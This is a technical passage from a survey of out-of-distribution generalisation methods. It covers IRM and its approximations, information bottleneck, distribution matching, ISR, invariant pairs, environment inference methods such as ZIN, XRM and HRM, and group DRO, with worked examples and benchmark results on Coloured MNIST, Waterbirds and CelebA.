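IRMv1 can also fail with unlimited data and the strongest possible penalty. Kamath and colleagues changed the two-feature example so that shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour agrees 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. Exact IRM outputs 0.8 when shape is +1 and −0.8 when shape is −1, whatever the colour. IRMv1 with an unlimited λ outputs 0.96 when shape and colour are both +1, and 0.29 when shape is +1 and colour is −1. ERM outputs 0.94 and 0.45 for the same two inputs, so IRMv1 depends on colour more than ERM does.

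This happens because IRMv1 checks one number per domain, whereas exact IRM checks every group of inputs. In the first domain, the average label is 0.95 when both features are +1 and 0.38 when only shape is +1. The outputs for these groups are 0.96, which is slightly too high, and 0.29, which is too low. Multiplying all the outputs by a larger number would improve the fit for the second group and worsen it for the first. In both domains, the two effects cancel exactly at a multiplier of 1.

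Adding more domains of this kind doesn't expose the problem, because the derivative for a fixed predictor changes linearly with colour's rate of agreement. If it is zero at two rates, it is zero at all of them. Adding domains can still change which predictor has the lowest training loss. Kamath and colleagues calculate that IRMv1 would switch to shape if colour's average agreement across the training domains were between 29% and 71%.

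All three predictors choose the label that shape indicates, so their accuracy is 90% in every domain, and the failure affects only their confidence. In a test domain where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the loss is 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for IRMv1. The failure doesn't occur in the original Coloured MNIST example, where shape is right 75% of the time. If we solve the equations for other rates of agreement, the extra solutions appear only when shape is right more than about 85% of the time (at least among predictors whose output changes sign when both features do).

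Kamath and colleagues then trained networks on images, using 100 random settings for each method. On the original Coloured MNIST, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. On the modified version, the two losses were about equal, although they had calculated that IRMv1 would do worse.

Arjovsky and colleagues chose their IRMv1 settings partly by performance in the test domain, which is impossible when that domain is really unseen. Kamath and colleagues instead chose the trained network with the best value of the training objective, and it did notably worse in the original test domain than a predictor that always outputs zero.

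### When is exact IRM the right choice?

These problems come from the approximation. Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that solving the exact problem gives the best predictor for unseen domains under certain conditions. They divide the input into two parts, which correspond to shape and colour, and consider every domain with the same P(Y given shape), however colour is related to the label.

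Across this family of domains, the best predictor that uses only shape has the lowest possible worst-case loss. For any domain, the family contains another where shape and label are unchanged but colour is pure noise. The shape predictor has the same loss in both domains, and a predictor that also uses colour can't do better than it in the second.

For exact IRM to find the shape predictor, Toyota and Fukumizu assume that

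- the training domains have the same invariance set as the whole family
- the training data cover every possible value of shape
- the representation has at least as many dimensions as shape
- the probability density of the label given shape is continuous, when the label is a number
- every shape leaves more than one label possible, when the label is a category.

The first assumption is the hardest to check, and they don't know what would guarantee it in such a broad family. It also isn't always necessary. In the two-feature example, the product of shape and colour passes in both training domains but would fail in a domain where colour always equals shape times label, because the product would then equal the label. The invariance sets therefore differ, but IRM still chooses shape.

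With a narrower family of domains, exact IRM can select the wrong invariant predictor. In Kamath and colleagues' earlier example, the loss from one invariant feature rises from 0.455 to 0.5 as the value zero becomes more common. A second invariant feature always has a loss of 0.47, and no invariant predictor can use both. If zeros are rare in the training domains, IRM selects the first feature, although its worst-case loss is higher.

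IRM can also reject shape if the mix of labels changes between domains, as often happens in anti-causal problems. *Rebalancing* corrects this by weighting the cases so that the labels have equal total weight in every domain. Suppose that shape matches the label in 75% of each class, but only 20% of the cases in one domain are positive. Rebalancing gives the positive cases in that domain a weight of 2.5 and the negative ones a weight of 0.625. Among cases with shape +1, the weighted share of positives rises from 0.43 to 0.75, the same as in a balanced domain. Rebalancing is harmful if shape causes the label, as in the version of the example where Wang and Veitch's rebalanced method output zero for every input.

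### When shape determines the label

Toyota and Fukumizu's last assumption excludes the common situation in which a feature fully determines the label. For example, people who label photographs of animals normally look at the animal, so its shape determines the label. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) calls such features *fully informative* and shows why they cause problems for IRM.

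In their simplest example, shape is 0 or 1 and always equals the label, while colour is 0 or 1 and usually equals it. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of shape and colour and predicts 1 if the result is at least half the sum of the weights. Any classifier that gives shape more weight than colour makes no errors in any training domain. All such classifiers have the lowest possible error rate in every domain, so they pass IRM's test when performance is measured by error rate. Adding more domains of the same kind would not rule out any of them.

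Using colour does no harm if its values stay within the range seen in training. But suppose the weights are 1 for shape and 0.5 for colour, so the threshold is 0.75, and a new domain contains a much stronger green, with a value of 3. An animal with shape 0 then scores 1.5, which is above the threshold, so the classifier mislabels it.

No method can guarantee the right answer if shape itself takes values that were absent from the training data. Suppose that every cow in the training data scores above 1 on some measure of body shape and every camel scores below −1. Any cut-off between −1 and 1 fits the data, but an animal that scores 0.5 is a cow under some of these cut-offs and a camel under others. Ahuja and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear classification. Linear regression is easier, because a straight line determined by the training data also applies outside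 their range.

When only colour goes beyond its range, they propose adding an *information bottleneck*. It selects the predictor whose output has the least entropy among those that pass the invariance test and have a low enough loss. This discourages using colour because colour adds variation that the prediction doesn't need. If colour matches shape 90% of the time, a representation that keeps both features has 1.47 bits of entropy, while shape alone has 1 bit and predicts the label just as well.

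The bottleneck can't replace the invariance test. In the original two-feature example, shape and colour each take 1 bit and colour predicts the label better, so compression alone would favour colour. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the two by adding the variance of the output to the IRMv1 objective, as a substitute for entropy, which is hard to optimise. They prove that the exact version of the combined method works in linear models, whether shape fully or only partly determines the label.

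The bottleneck also counteracts the slow learning that Nagarajan and colleagues found in ERM. In the simplest example, where colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, the bottleneck with a particular penalty strength reduces colour's weight to at most 0.1% of shape's. After the same training time, colour's weight under ERM is still at least 9% of shape's.

Ahuja and colleagues tested the methods on two versions of Coloured MNIST (one with some labels flipped and one without), the camera-trap photographs, and a dataset made from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The table gives average test accuracy.

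| Dataset | ERM | ERM + bottleneck | IRMv1 | IRMv1 + bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, some labels flipped | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Coloured MNIST, no labels flipped | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Camera traps | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The first two rows fit the theory well. The invariance penalty accounts for most of the difference when labels are flipped, and the bottleneck accounts for most of it when they are not. ERM with a bottleneck scores 50% in the first row, which is what guessing would achieve with two classes, so it may have stopped using colour without learning shape.

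The results in the other rows are less clear. On COCO, the combined method did worse than the bottleneck alone, and IRMv1's scores had a standard deviation of ten points. On a simulated version of the cow and camel problem, the combined method made no errors with three training domains, but with six its error rate was 43%, compared with 2% for the bottleneck alone. So a method that theory supports in both situations can still fail in practice if its two penalties are hard to balance.

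### Matching distributions

Other methods compare the distribution of the representation Φ between domains. *Marginal matching* makes P(Φ) the same in every domain, so it treats a feature as spurious if some of its values are more common in one domain than in another. *Class-conditional matching* instead makes P(Φ given Y) the same in every domain, for each label Y.

A method can match the distributions of the representation Φ(X) across domains by penalising differences in their means and covariances. It can also train a second network to predict the domain from Φ(X), while training the main network to predict the label and make the second network's predictions fail. For class-conditional matching, the second network also receives the label. If the second network can't do better than chance, Φ(X) contains no usable information about the domain.

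In the two-feature example, both labels and both colours are equally common in every domain. We can check all fifteen groupings of the four inputs against each criterion to see which grouping an ideal method would choose.

| What must be the same in both training domains | Groupings that pass | Most predictive one | Loss in the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ERM) | All fifteen | Shape and colour together | 0.985 |
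| P(Φ) | Shape; colour; everything in one group | Colour | 1.305 |
| P(Φ given Y) | Shape; everything in one group | Shape | 0.375 |
| P(Y given Φ) | Shape; the product; everything in one group | Shape | 0.375 |

Marginal matching produces a worse model than ERM does. Shape and colour indicate the same label in 70% of cases in the first domain and 65% in the second, so a representation that keeps both has a different distribution in each domain. The method therefore has to discard one of them, and it discards shape because colour predicts the label better. The resulting model relies on colour alone, whereas the ERM model also used shape to moderate its confidence.

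Class-conditional matching works in this example because the label causes both features. It fails when shape causes the label and some shapes become more common. In the earlier case where the share of +1 shapes rose from 50% to 80%, it would discard shape even though the probability of each label given the shape hadn't changed. Wang and Veitch's theorem shows that the safe criterion depends on the causal structure.

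### Finding the spurious directions directly

A penalty can leave a network stuck in a poor solution, because training adjusts the weights in small steps and may reach a point where no small step helps. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) avoids this in a linear model by calculating the spurious directions and removing them. Its main method, *ISR-Mean*, assumes that the label causes the features and treats a direction as spurious if a class's average along it differs between domains.

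Suppose that a medical scan has three features, lesion size, exposure and contrast, and that positive cases have these averages in three domains:

| | Lesion size | Exposure | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Domain 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Domain 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the rows | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

ISR-Mean first calculates these class averages, then subtracts their average from every row. This makes lesion size zero in every row and leaves only the differences in exposure and contrast.

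Next, it computes the covariance matrix of the three rows and finds its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue measures how much the class averages vary along that direction. Here the eigenvalue is 1/3 for the difference between exposure and contrast, 1/9 for their sum, and zero for lesion size.

The method then takes the directions with the largest eigenvalues, as many as there are spurious features, and keeps only the *null space*, which is everything perpendicular to them (here, lesion size). Finally, it trains an ordinary linear classifier on what is left.

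The same steps work when each measurement, such as a pixel, mixes invariant and spurious features. The class averages then vary along directions that the spurious features produce, and the null space excludes all their contributions. With only the first two domains, the sum of exposure and contrast would also have an eigenvalue of zero, and the method couldn't distinguish it from lesion size. Wang and colleagues prove that ISR-Mean needs one more domain than there are spurious features, as IRM does in the same model. But with enough domains and data, ISR-Mean is certain to reach the right answer, because standard algorithms reliably compute eigenvectors and train linear classifiers.

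Fewer domains can be enough when there are more classes, because each class's average may move in a different direction. With 16 spurious features and four classes, five domains can be enough instead of 17.

Another version, *ISR-Cov*, compares the covariances of a class across domains instead of its averages. If the noise in the spurious features has a different variance in two domains, subtracting one covariance matrix from the other cancels the invariant features and leaves the spurious ones. The null space of the difference is the invariant part. Two domains are enough for any number of spurious features because the model assumes that the variance changes by the same amount in every spurious direction. If the variance is almost the same in both domains, sampling noise can hide the difference, so Wang and colleagues also developed a version that combines the results from several pairs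 of domains.

In simulations with five invariant and five spurious features and 10,000 cases per domain, ISR-Mean matched a model with no access to the spurious correlations once it had more than five domains. ISR-Cov needed only two domains when its assumption about variances held.

Photographs don't follow a linear model, so Wang and colleagues applied the methods to the internal features of trained networks and replaced only the last layer. They used each value of a known spurious attribute as a domain. For Waterbirds, pictures with water backgrounds formed one domain and pictures with land backgrounds formed the other. MultiNLI, the text dataset in the table below, contains pairs of sentences, and the contradictory pairs often include negation words. The figures in the table are worst-group accuracies.

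| Dataset | ERM | ERM, then ISR-Mean | ERM, then ISR-Cov | Group DRO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% | 88.2% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 78.4% |

Both methods made the ERM-trained networks considerably more robust without retraining them, but neither matched Group DRO, which uses the attribute throughout training. Applying the methods to networks already trained with Group DRO changed worst-group accuracy by less than three points, and in one case reduced it slightly. On CelebA, ISR-Cov also lowered the average accuracy of the ERM-trained networks from 95.1% to 90.1%.

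### Augmentation and paired examples

We can remove a shortcut without comparing domains if we can change the irrelevant feature ourselves. *Augmentation* adds edited copies of the training examples and gives them the original labels. If every digit appears once in red and once in green, colour agrees with the label exactly half the time in each domain and is independent of shape, so ERM uses shape alone.

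Augmentation with a full set of edited copies lets us require counterfactual invariance directly, whether the label causes the shape or the shape causes the label. Matching P(Φ), P(Φ given Y) or P(Y given Φ) enforces only a consequence of counterfactual invariance, and each consequence holds only in some causal structures.

But the edits have to cover every image and every shortcut. Suppose we randomise the colour of some images in the pooled training data of the two-feature example. Once we have done this to 29% of them, colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time, and ERM's predicted labels follow shape, but its confidence still depends on colour until we have randomised all the images. Recolouring also doesn't remove other shortcuts, such as line thickness. And the edits must not change the correct label. We can turn a photograph of a cow upside down, for example, but not a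 6, because it would become a 9.

Complete sets of edits are rare outside simple examples. In *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025) ask how much a learner can do with a few pairs of inputs that should get the same prediction. They describe two ways to obtain such pairs. If an expert knows which feature is irrelevant, someone can edit it, for instance by changing the background of a photograph. If nobody knows the irrelevant features, a hospital can still scan the same patient on two X-ray machines, since both scans should lead to the same diagnosis.

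Bai and colleagues call two inputs an *invariant pair* if the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss gives both the same output. They prove that two versions of the same case from different domains form such a pair if the domains change only variables that do not cause the label, directly or indirectly. Their method, *Noisy Counterfactual Matching*, trains with ERM under the constraint that the predictor gives both inputs in each pair the same output.

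For a linear predictor, each constraint is a single equation. Suppose that moving a patient to another machine raises the exposure by 2 and lowers the contrast by 1. The outputs are equal only if

2 × (weight on exposure) − (weight on contrast) = 0.

A predictor could still use both features by giving contrast twice the weight of exposure. If a pair from a third machine differs by 1 in both features, the two weights must also add up to zero, so both must be zero. The lesion is the same in both scans of each patient, so the constraints don't restrict its weight. In the ideal case, each pair eliminates one spurious feature, so eliminating 16 requires 16 well-chosen pairs. The pairs don't need diagnoses, and the labelled training data can all come from one domain.

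In real pairs, the patient may move between scans and the lesion may look slightly different. With three features, three such pairs could force all the weights to zero, including the one on the lesion. Bai and colleagues designed their method to tolerate this noise. For linear causal models, they prove that the error in a new domain is at most the error in the training domain plus a term that depends on the diversity and quality of the pairs. Ten pairs from the same two machines may all differ in nearly the same way, so they could be little more useful than one pair.

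They also report that a small set of pairs improved robustness on synthetic data and on several real datasets, where they trained a linear classifier on the features of a pretrained network. The proof still depends on the assumption about what can change within a pair. If one scanner is too coarse to show small lesions, pairing its scans with those from a better scanner would teach the model to ignore small lesions.

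### Do these methods beat ERM?

When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed in 2020, they compared ERM with many of the methods then available and found none that reliably did better. Kamath and colleagues summarise the result as ERM, with current models and data augmentation, being state of the art in practice. Little had changed by 2025, when Bai and colleagues wrote that methods based on invariant representations often do worse than ERM on modern benchmarks. They suspect that the methods need strong assumptions that real data don't satisfy.

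Theory gives little reason to expect IRM to outperform ERM on most of DomainBed. In six of the seven datasets, the domains differ mostly in their images, not in how the images relate to the label. If the object in the picture determines the label in every domain, P(Y given X) is the same across domains, and the whole input passes the invariance test. Exact IRM then has nothing to remove, and its best predictor is the same as ERM's. A model may still fail on unfamiliar kinds of images, but IRM's test doesn't address that problem.

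In Coloured MNIST, colour does have an unstable relation to the label, but ERM does badly on only one of the three splits, the one that holds out the domain where that relation is reversed. If a method raised accuracy on that split from 10% to the ideal 75% and changed nothing else, the average for Coloured MNIST would rise by about 22 points, but the average over all seven datasets would rise by only three. A method could therefore remove a shortcut perfectly and still look like a minor improvement.

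More recent results on datasets with a known shortcut are mixed. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reported that IRM beat ERM by one to eight points on Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, in both the low-diversity and high-diversity settings. But Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested ERM and five alternatives in the same year, and all six scored around 10% in the reversed domain of Coloured MNIST, whereas Ahuja and colleagues reported 67% for IRMv1.

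The way researchers choose settings could explain much of such a gap, though the papers may also have used different set-ups. Ahuja and colleagues followed Arjovsky and colleagues' tuning procedure on this dataset, so the test domain probably influenced their choice. Choosing by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains would favour a model that uses colour. A method can therefore produce a good model during tuning but still score worse in a comparison because that model is not selected.

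The large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA also depend on unusually helpful domain labels. Wang and colleagues treated water and land backgrounds as two domains, so the labels directly marked the shortcut. Hospital or camera names would have been less direct, because two hospitals differ in many ways. ISR-Mean doesn't need a domain label for every image, though. With labels for a random 10% of the Waterbirds training images, it still raised worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 73.4%.

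## What can be done when the data carry no domain labels?

The methods in the previous section require a record of which cases came from the same domain, or at least which pairs should get the same prediction. Many datasets lack this record because someone merged scans from several hospitals or photographs from many websites without noting the source. We can still split the pooled data into domains ourselves, but many splits are possible, and different ones make different features spurious.

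### Two ways to split one pool

Suppose we pool 10,000 cases from the two-feature example, half from each training domain, and lose the record of which domain each case came from. Shape matches the label in 7,500 of them and colour in 8,500. Here are two ways to divide the pool into halves of 5,000.

| Which features match the label | Pool | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6,375 | 3,375 and 3,000 | 3,400 and 2,975 |
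| Shape only | 1,125 | 375 and 750 | 600 and 525 |
| Colour only | 2,125 | 1,125 and 1,000 | 850 and 1,275 |
| Neither | 375 | 125 and 250 | 150 and 225 |
| *Shape's agreement* | 75% | 75% and 75% | 80% and 70% |
| *Colour's agreement* | 85% | 90% and 80% | 85% and 85% |

The first split restores the original domains, and comparing its halves makes colour spurious, while comparing the halves of the second makes shape spurious. A random split would leave both features stable, and its halves would lack the diversity that *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* shows is necessary for recovering the invariant part. The pooled data alone give no reason to prefer any of these splits.

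*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) uses the same proportions to show that the problem goes beyond an odd choice of split. It describes two causal processes that could each have produced this pool. In one, shape determines the label, apart from random flips, and the label produces the colour at a rate that varies between domains. In the other, colour and shape swap roles. A learner that sees only the pool must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

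They then prove more generally that, for any pooled distribution of this kind, another choice of invariant and spurious features would generate the same distribution, and some features that were spurious under the first choice would be invariant under the second. More data can't help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows the distribution exactly.

Lin and colleagues also built both versions as image datasets and tested them in a domain where the unstable feature matches the label only 10% of the time. ERM scored 14.5% when shape was the reliable feature and 80.1% when colour was. IRM, which uses the domain labels, scored 66.4% and 84.7% respectively.

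Unlabelled inputs don't show which features are spurious either, because spurious and non-spurious features both help to describe the input. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) makes this point about active learning, where a model chooses which unlabelled cases people should label next.

### Using a clue about the source

Data often include information about their source, such as a date or a location. Lin and colleagues call this *auxiliary information*, Z, and their method, ZIN, uses it to infer the domains. A function ρ(Z) divides each case's weight among a fixed number of domains. For a given representation, ZIN compares the loss of one shared classifier with the loss of separate classifiers, one fitted to each inferred domain. If the separate classifiers do better, the relation between the representation and the label differs between domains, and the difference in loss becomes a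 penalty. Training adjusts ρ to maximise this penalty and adjusts the representation to keep it small.

Lin and colleagues prove that this finds the invariant features under two conditions, along with some technical assumptions:

- however we divide the cases by Z, the division tells us nothing more about the label once we know the invariant features
- for every spurious feature, some division by Z does tell us more about the label than that feature alone.

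Suppose the images in the first training domain were all taken in the morning and those in the second in the afternoon. Given the shape, 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label remain, whether or not we know the time. Given the colour, 0.610 bits remain if we don't know the time and 0.595 if we do. Both conditions hold, so ZIN would penalise colour and keep shape, although it would take a lot of data to detect the 0.015-bit difference for colour.

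The first condition excludes many convenient choices of Z. If a clinic stores the scans of sick and healthy patients in separate folders, the folder name reveals the label. Dividing the scans by folder would reduce the uncertainty about the label given shape from 0.81 bits to zero, and ZIN would penalise shape too. Lin and colleagues show that the condition also fails if ρ can assign each case freely according to its input and label. A suitable Z must therefore contain information that can't be derived from the pooled data.

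Their theorem also assumes that adding another feature never reduces a spurious feature's penalty to zero. The photographer's signature in the cat and dog photographs violates this assumption because it is unstable only when used alone.

Lin and colleagues tested ZIN on CelebA, with smiling as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. In the worst test domain, ERM and ZIN with a single annotated attribute as Z both had an accuracy of 47.6%. ZIN reached 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, while IRM with domains based on gender reached 75.0%. One of the seven attributes was high cheekbones, which may be an effect of the label because smiling lifts the cheeks. That would violate the first condition. In a task that classified land cover from satellite data, accuracy on a new continent was 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute this difference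 to climate carrying information about the land cover itself.

### Splitting the data by a model's mistakes

If no such clue exists, we can try to infer the domains from a model's errors. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, do this in three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed and give each training case a probability of belonging to each of two domains. Adjust these probabilities to make the IRM penalty on the reference model as large as possible.
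3. Train a new model on the inferred domains with a method that needs domain labels, such as IRM.

The second step is to divide the data into the domains across which the reference model is least stable. Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only the spurious feature, one such division puts the cases where that feature matches the label in one domain and the rest in the other.

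In the two-feature example, ERM predicts the same labels as colour alone. Splitting the pool into cases the reference model gets right and cases it gets wrong therefore gives domains of 8,500 and 1,500 cases. Colour matches the label in every case in the first domain and in none in the second, while shape matches in 75% of each. Colour differs much more between these domains than between the original ones, where it matched in 90% and 80% of cases, so an invariance penalty will easily rule it out. On Coloured MNIST, Creager and colleagues report 68.4% accuracy in the reversed domain with inferred domains, against 65.5% for IRM with the original ones, though the difference is within the variation between runs.

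But a split like this can make any imperfect feature look spurious. The split targeted colour because the reference model relied on colour, so the method assumes that ordinary training learns the spurious feature.

That assumption fails if we flip only 5% of the labels in Coloured MNIST instead of 25%. Shape then matches the label 95% of the time and colour matches it 85% of the time in the pooled data, so an ideal reference model relies on shape. Splitting the pool into the examples this model gets right and those it gets wrong creates one domain where shape always matches the label and another where it never does, while colour matches 85% of the time in both. The invariance penalty therefore penalises reliance on shape, so the new model uses colour and is right only 10% of the time in the reversed domain, where the reference model would have scored 95%.

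Creager and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments. With less than 10% of labels flipped, ERM did well and their method failed. When they replaced the reference model with a hand-coded one that used only colour, their method worked at every noise level. The opposite problem occurs on Lin and colleagues' dataset with reliable colour. The reference model relies on colour, which is the feature to keep, and environment inference scored 17.8%.

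The amount of training also affects the inferred domains. On Waterbirds, ERM eventually classifies every training image correctly, which leaves no mistakes to divide the data by. Creager and colleagues got better domains from a partly trained reference model, and suspect that networks learn easy features, such as the background, first.

### Making the reference model take the shortcut

Other methods are designed to make the reference model depend on the feature that is easiest to learn, even if another feature predicts better. One such method, FEED, randomly divides the training cases into two domains and trains the reference model on only one. After each pass through the data, it moves the cases the model gets right into that domain and the cases it gets wrong into the other. The model therefore trains on more and more cases that fit its current rule and has little chance to memorise the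 exceptions.

FEED also uses a *generalised cross-entropy* loss, which multiplies each case's usual effect on the weights by p^q, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label and q is a setting. If q is 0.7, a case with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its effect, while one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%. This strengthens whatever the network learns first. With 5% of the labels flipped, FEED could still produce domains that expose colour if the network learns colour before shape.

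Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, train two networks on separate random halves of the data. Each network also predicts labels for the half it hasn't seen. When it confidently contradicts a label, the method often changes the label to match the prediction, and the other network then trains on the changed label. Both networks come to rely more and more on the easy feature. After training, the examples whose original label either network gets wrong form one domain, and the rest form the other. The researchers choose the settings that produce the most changed labels, so they don't need validation data with domain labels.

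They tested XRM on four versions of Coloured MNIST, with group DRO as the final training method. The table gives accuracy in a test domain where the unreliable feature matches the label 10% of the time.

| Reliable feature | Agreement in the pool (shape, colour) | ERM | XRM, then group DRO | Reliable feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75%, 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Colour | 75%, 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
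| Shape | 85%, 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 85%, 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |

The first two rows have the same pooled distribution, as do the last two. XRM does better than ERM when shape is the reliable feature and worse when colour is, regardless of which feature predicts better in the pooled data. Both XRM and FEED rely on the unstated assumption that the feature a network learns most easily is the spurious one.

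Some methods treat early learning of a feature as a sign that it is a shortcut. This is often plausible, but it can be wrong. Suppose that fluid in the lungs shows up on a scan as a large bright area, while the scanner leaves a faint texture that happens to be more common among sick patients. A network would probably learn the bright area first, so such a method would push the final model away from the fluid and towards the texture.

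Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how much the division depends on the reference model. Let ρ be the share of cases where the spurious feature matches the label, and ε the share where the reference model departs from that feature. If the departures are equally common in both kinds of case, the share of its mistakes that are genuine exceptions to the shortcut is

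(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

In Waterbirds, ρ is 0.95. If ε is 0.02, about 72% of the mistakes are exceptions, compared with 5% of the whole training set. If ε is 0.2, the share falls to 17%, and most of the second domain is ordinary cases that the model happened to get wrong.

### Alternating between domains and features

*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, by Liu and colleagues, addresses a circular problem. We need the unstable features to infer useful domains, but we need the domains to find the unstable features. Their algorithm alternates between inferring domains and finding unstable features, so that each step improves the other without a separate reference model.

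The first step groups the cases by how the label depends on the features currently considered unstable, which at the start are all the features. Each group has its own prediction rule, and a case is more likely to belong to a group whose rule predicts its label well. The second step treats these groups as domains and learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature, while penalising features whose effect on the loss differs between groups. The next round groups the cases using only the features with low weights, which should make the groups differ more clearly in those features.

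Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which 95% of the 2,000 training cases came from one domain and the rest from another where the spurious correlation was reversed. Over ten test domains, the largest error was 0.608 for ERM, 0.577 after one round of their algorithm and 0.465 after the full procedure, compared with 0.472 for IRM with the true domain labels. But when Lin and colleagues ran the algorithm on a simulated classification task where the correlation changed over time, its accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

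The algorithm relies on the assumption that, within the pooled data, the relation to the label varies more for spurious features than for causal ones. As a counterexample, suppose that smoking reduces lung function much more in people who have worked with asbestos, and nobody recorded the exposure. Suppose also that a scanner artefact predicts lung function equally well throughout the training data but not at other hospitals. The first step may then separate exposed people from the rest, because that division explains the data best. Since the effect of smoking differs between the two groups, the second step rejects smoking and keeps the artefact.

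The algorithm also needs inputs that are already meaningful variables, such as age or floor area, because it selects features by weighting each input. It can't be applied directly to the pixels of a photograph.

### When someone has labelled the suspect attribute

Sometimes the domains are unknown but people have annotated the attribute that they suspect, such as the background of every bird photograph. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) divides the cases into groups by label and attribute, then looks for the predictor whose highest loss in any group is as low as possible:

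minimise, over predictors f, the largest R_g(f) among the groups g.

In practice, training keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high.

In the two-feature example, annotating colour gives four groups. ERM's average loss is 0.06 in the two groups where colour matches the label and 1.09 in the two where it doesn't. The predictor that minimises the highest group loss outputs ±0.5 according to shape and ignores colour, and its average loss is 0.375 in every group. Exact IRM, which compares the training domains, gives the same predictor.

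If we annotate shape instead, the best predictor outputs ±0.7 according to colour and ignores shape. Its loss is 0.255 in every group, which is lower than the shape predictor's, but 1.305 in the original test domain. So group DRO removes whichever feature someone chose to annotate, and we could not detect a bad choice from the pooled data.

Even a good choice protects only against changes in how common the groups are. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the methods it compared.

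*Last-layer retraining* can work with fewer annotations. It freezes all but the last layer of a network trained by ERM, then retrains that layer on a set where all the groups are equally common. In a balanced version of the two-feature example, colour matches the label half the time, so it doesn't help the new last layer predict the label. The last layer of ResNet-50, the image network in many of these comparisons, has only about 4,000 of the network's 24 million weights when there are two classes, so a small annotated set can be enough. The method can only work if the frozen layers already encode the reliable feature, such as the shape of a bird, because retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature the network never learned to represent.

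### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, but only 56 show a waterbird on land and 184 a landbird on water. CelebA has 162,770 training images, of which 1,387 show blond men. In 2020, Creager and colleagues reported that their method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO using the true groups. The table shows worst-group accuracies from a 2026 comparison by Garg and colleagues. They took every score except their own method's from earlier papers, so the experiments may differ in more than the method.

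| Method | Group labels used in | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| ExMap | Nothing | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Neural classification trees | Nothing | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| Just train twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Environment inference | Validation | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.1% | 86.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% |

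*Just train twice* trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. ExMap groups the images by which regions influenced the prediction. Garg and colleagues' neural classification trees repeatedly divide the cases by whether the model gets them right and keep the branches in the final classifier. On Waterbirds, the branches for difficult cases collected 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land.

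Methods without group labels now come close to group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA. *SAGE* (2026), which adds generated images to the training data, reports improving on the best competing method without group labels by 0.8 points on Waterbirds and 7.7 on CelebA.

The second column matters because a method can train without group labels and still use them to choose its settings, as environment inference did. In the scores Pezeshki and colleagues list, removing the annotations from the validation data lowers environment inference from 78.7% to 64.5% on Waterbirds and from 77.8% to 41.7% on CelebA. Just train twice falls from 86.7% to 71.2% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 48.3% on CelebA. The annotated validation images, about 1,200 for Waterbirds and 20,000 for CelebA, can therefore account for most of a method's apparent success. XRM followed by group DRO reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1%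 on CelebA without any group annotations, about the same as group DRO with human annotations in the same experiments.

Both datasets also suit methods that look for an easy shortcut with a few exceptions. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) includes a version of Waterbirds where every training bird has its usual background, so there are no exceptions. On this version, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.4%. The accuracy of *Learning from failure*, which gives extra weight to cases that are hard for a deliberately biased model, fell from 79.1% to 61.5%. It still beat ERM, but it can't have done so by finding training images where the bird and background don't match. Group DRO would have no data for two of the four groups.

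Methods that do well on Waterbirds don't reliably do well on other datasets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) reports that results on Waterbirds and CelebA are only mildly correlated, and that the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

### What takes the place of the domains?

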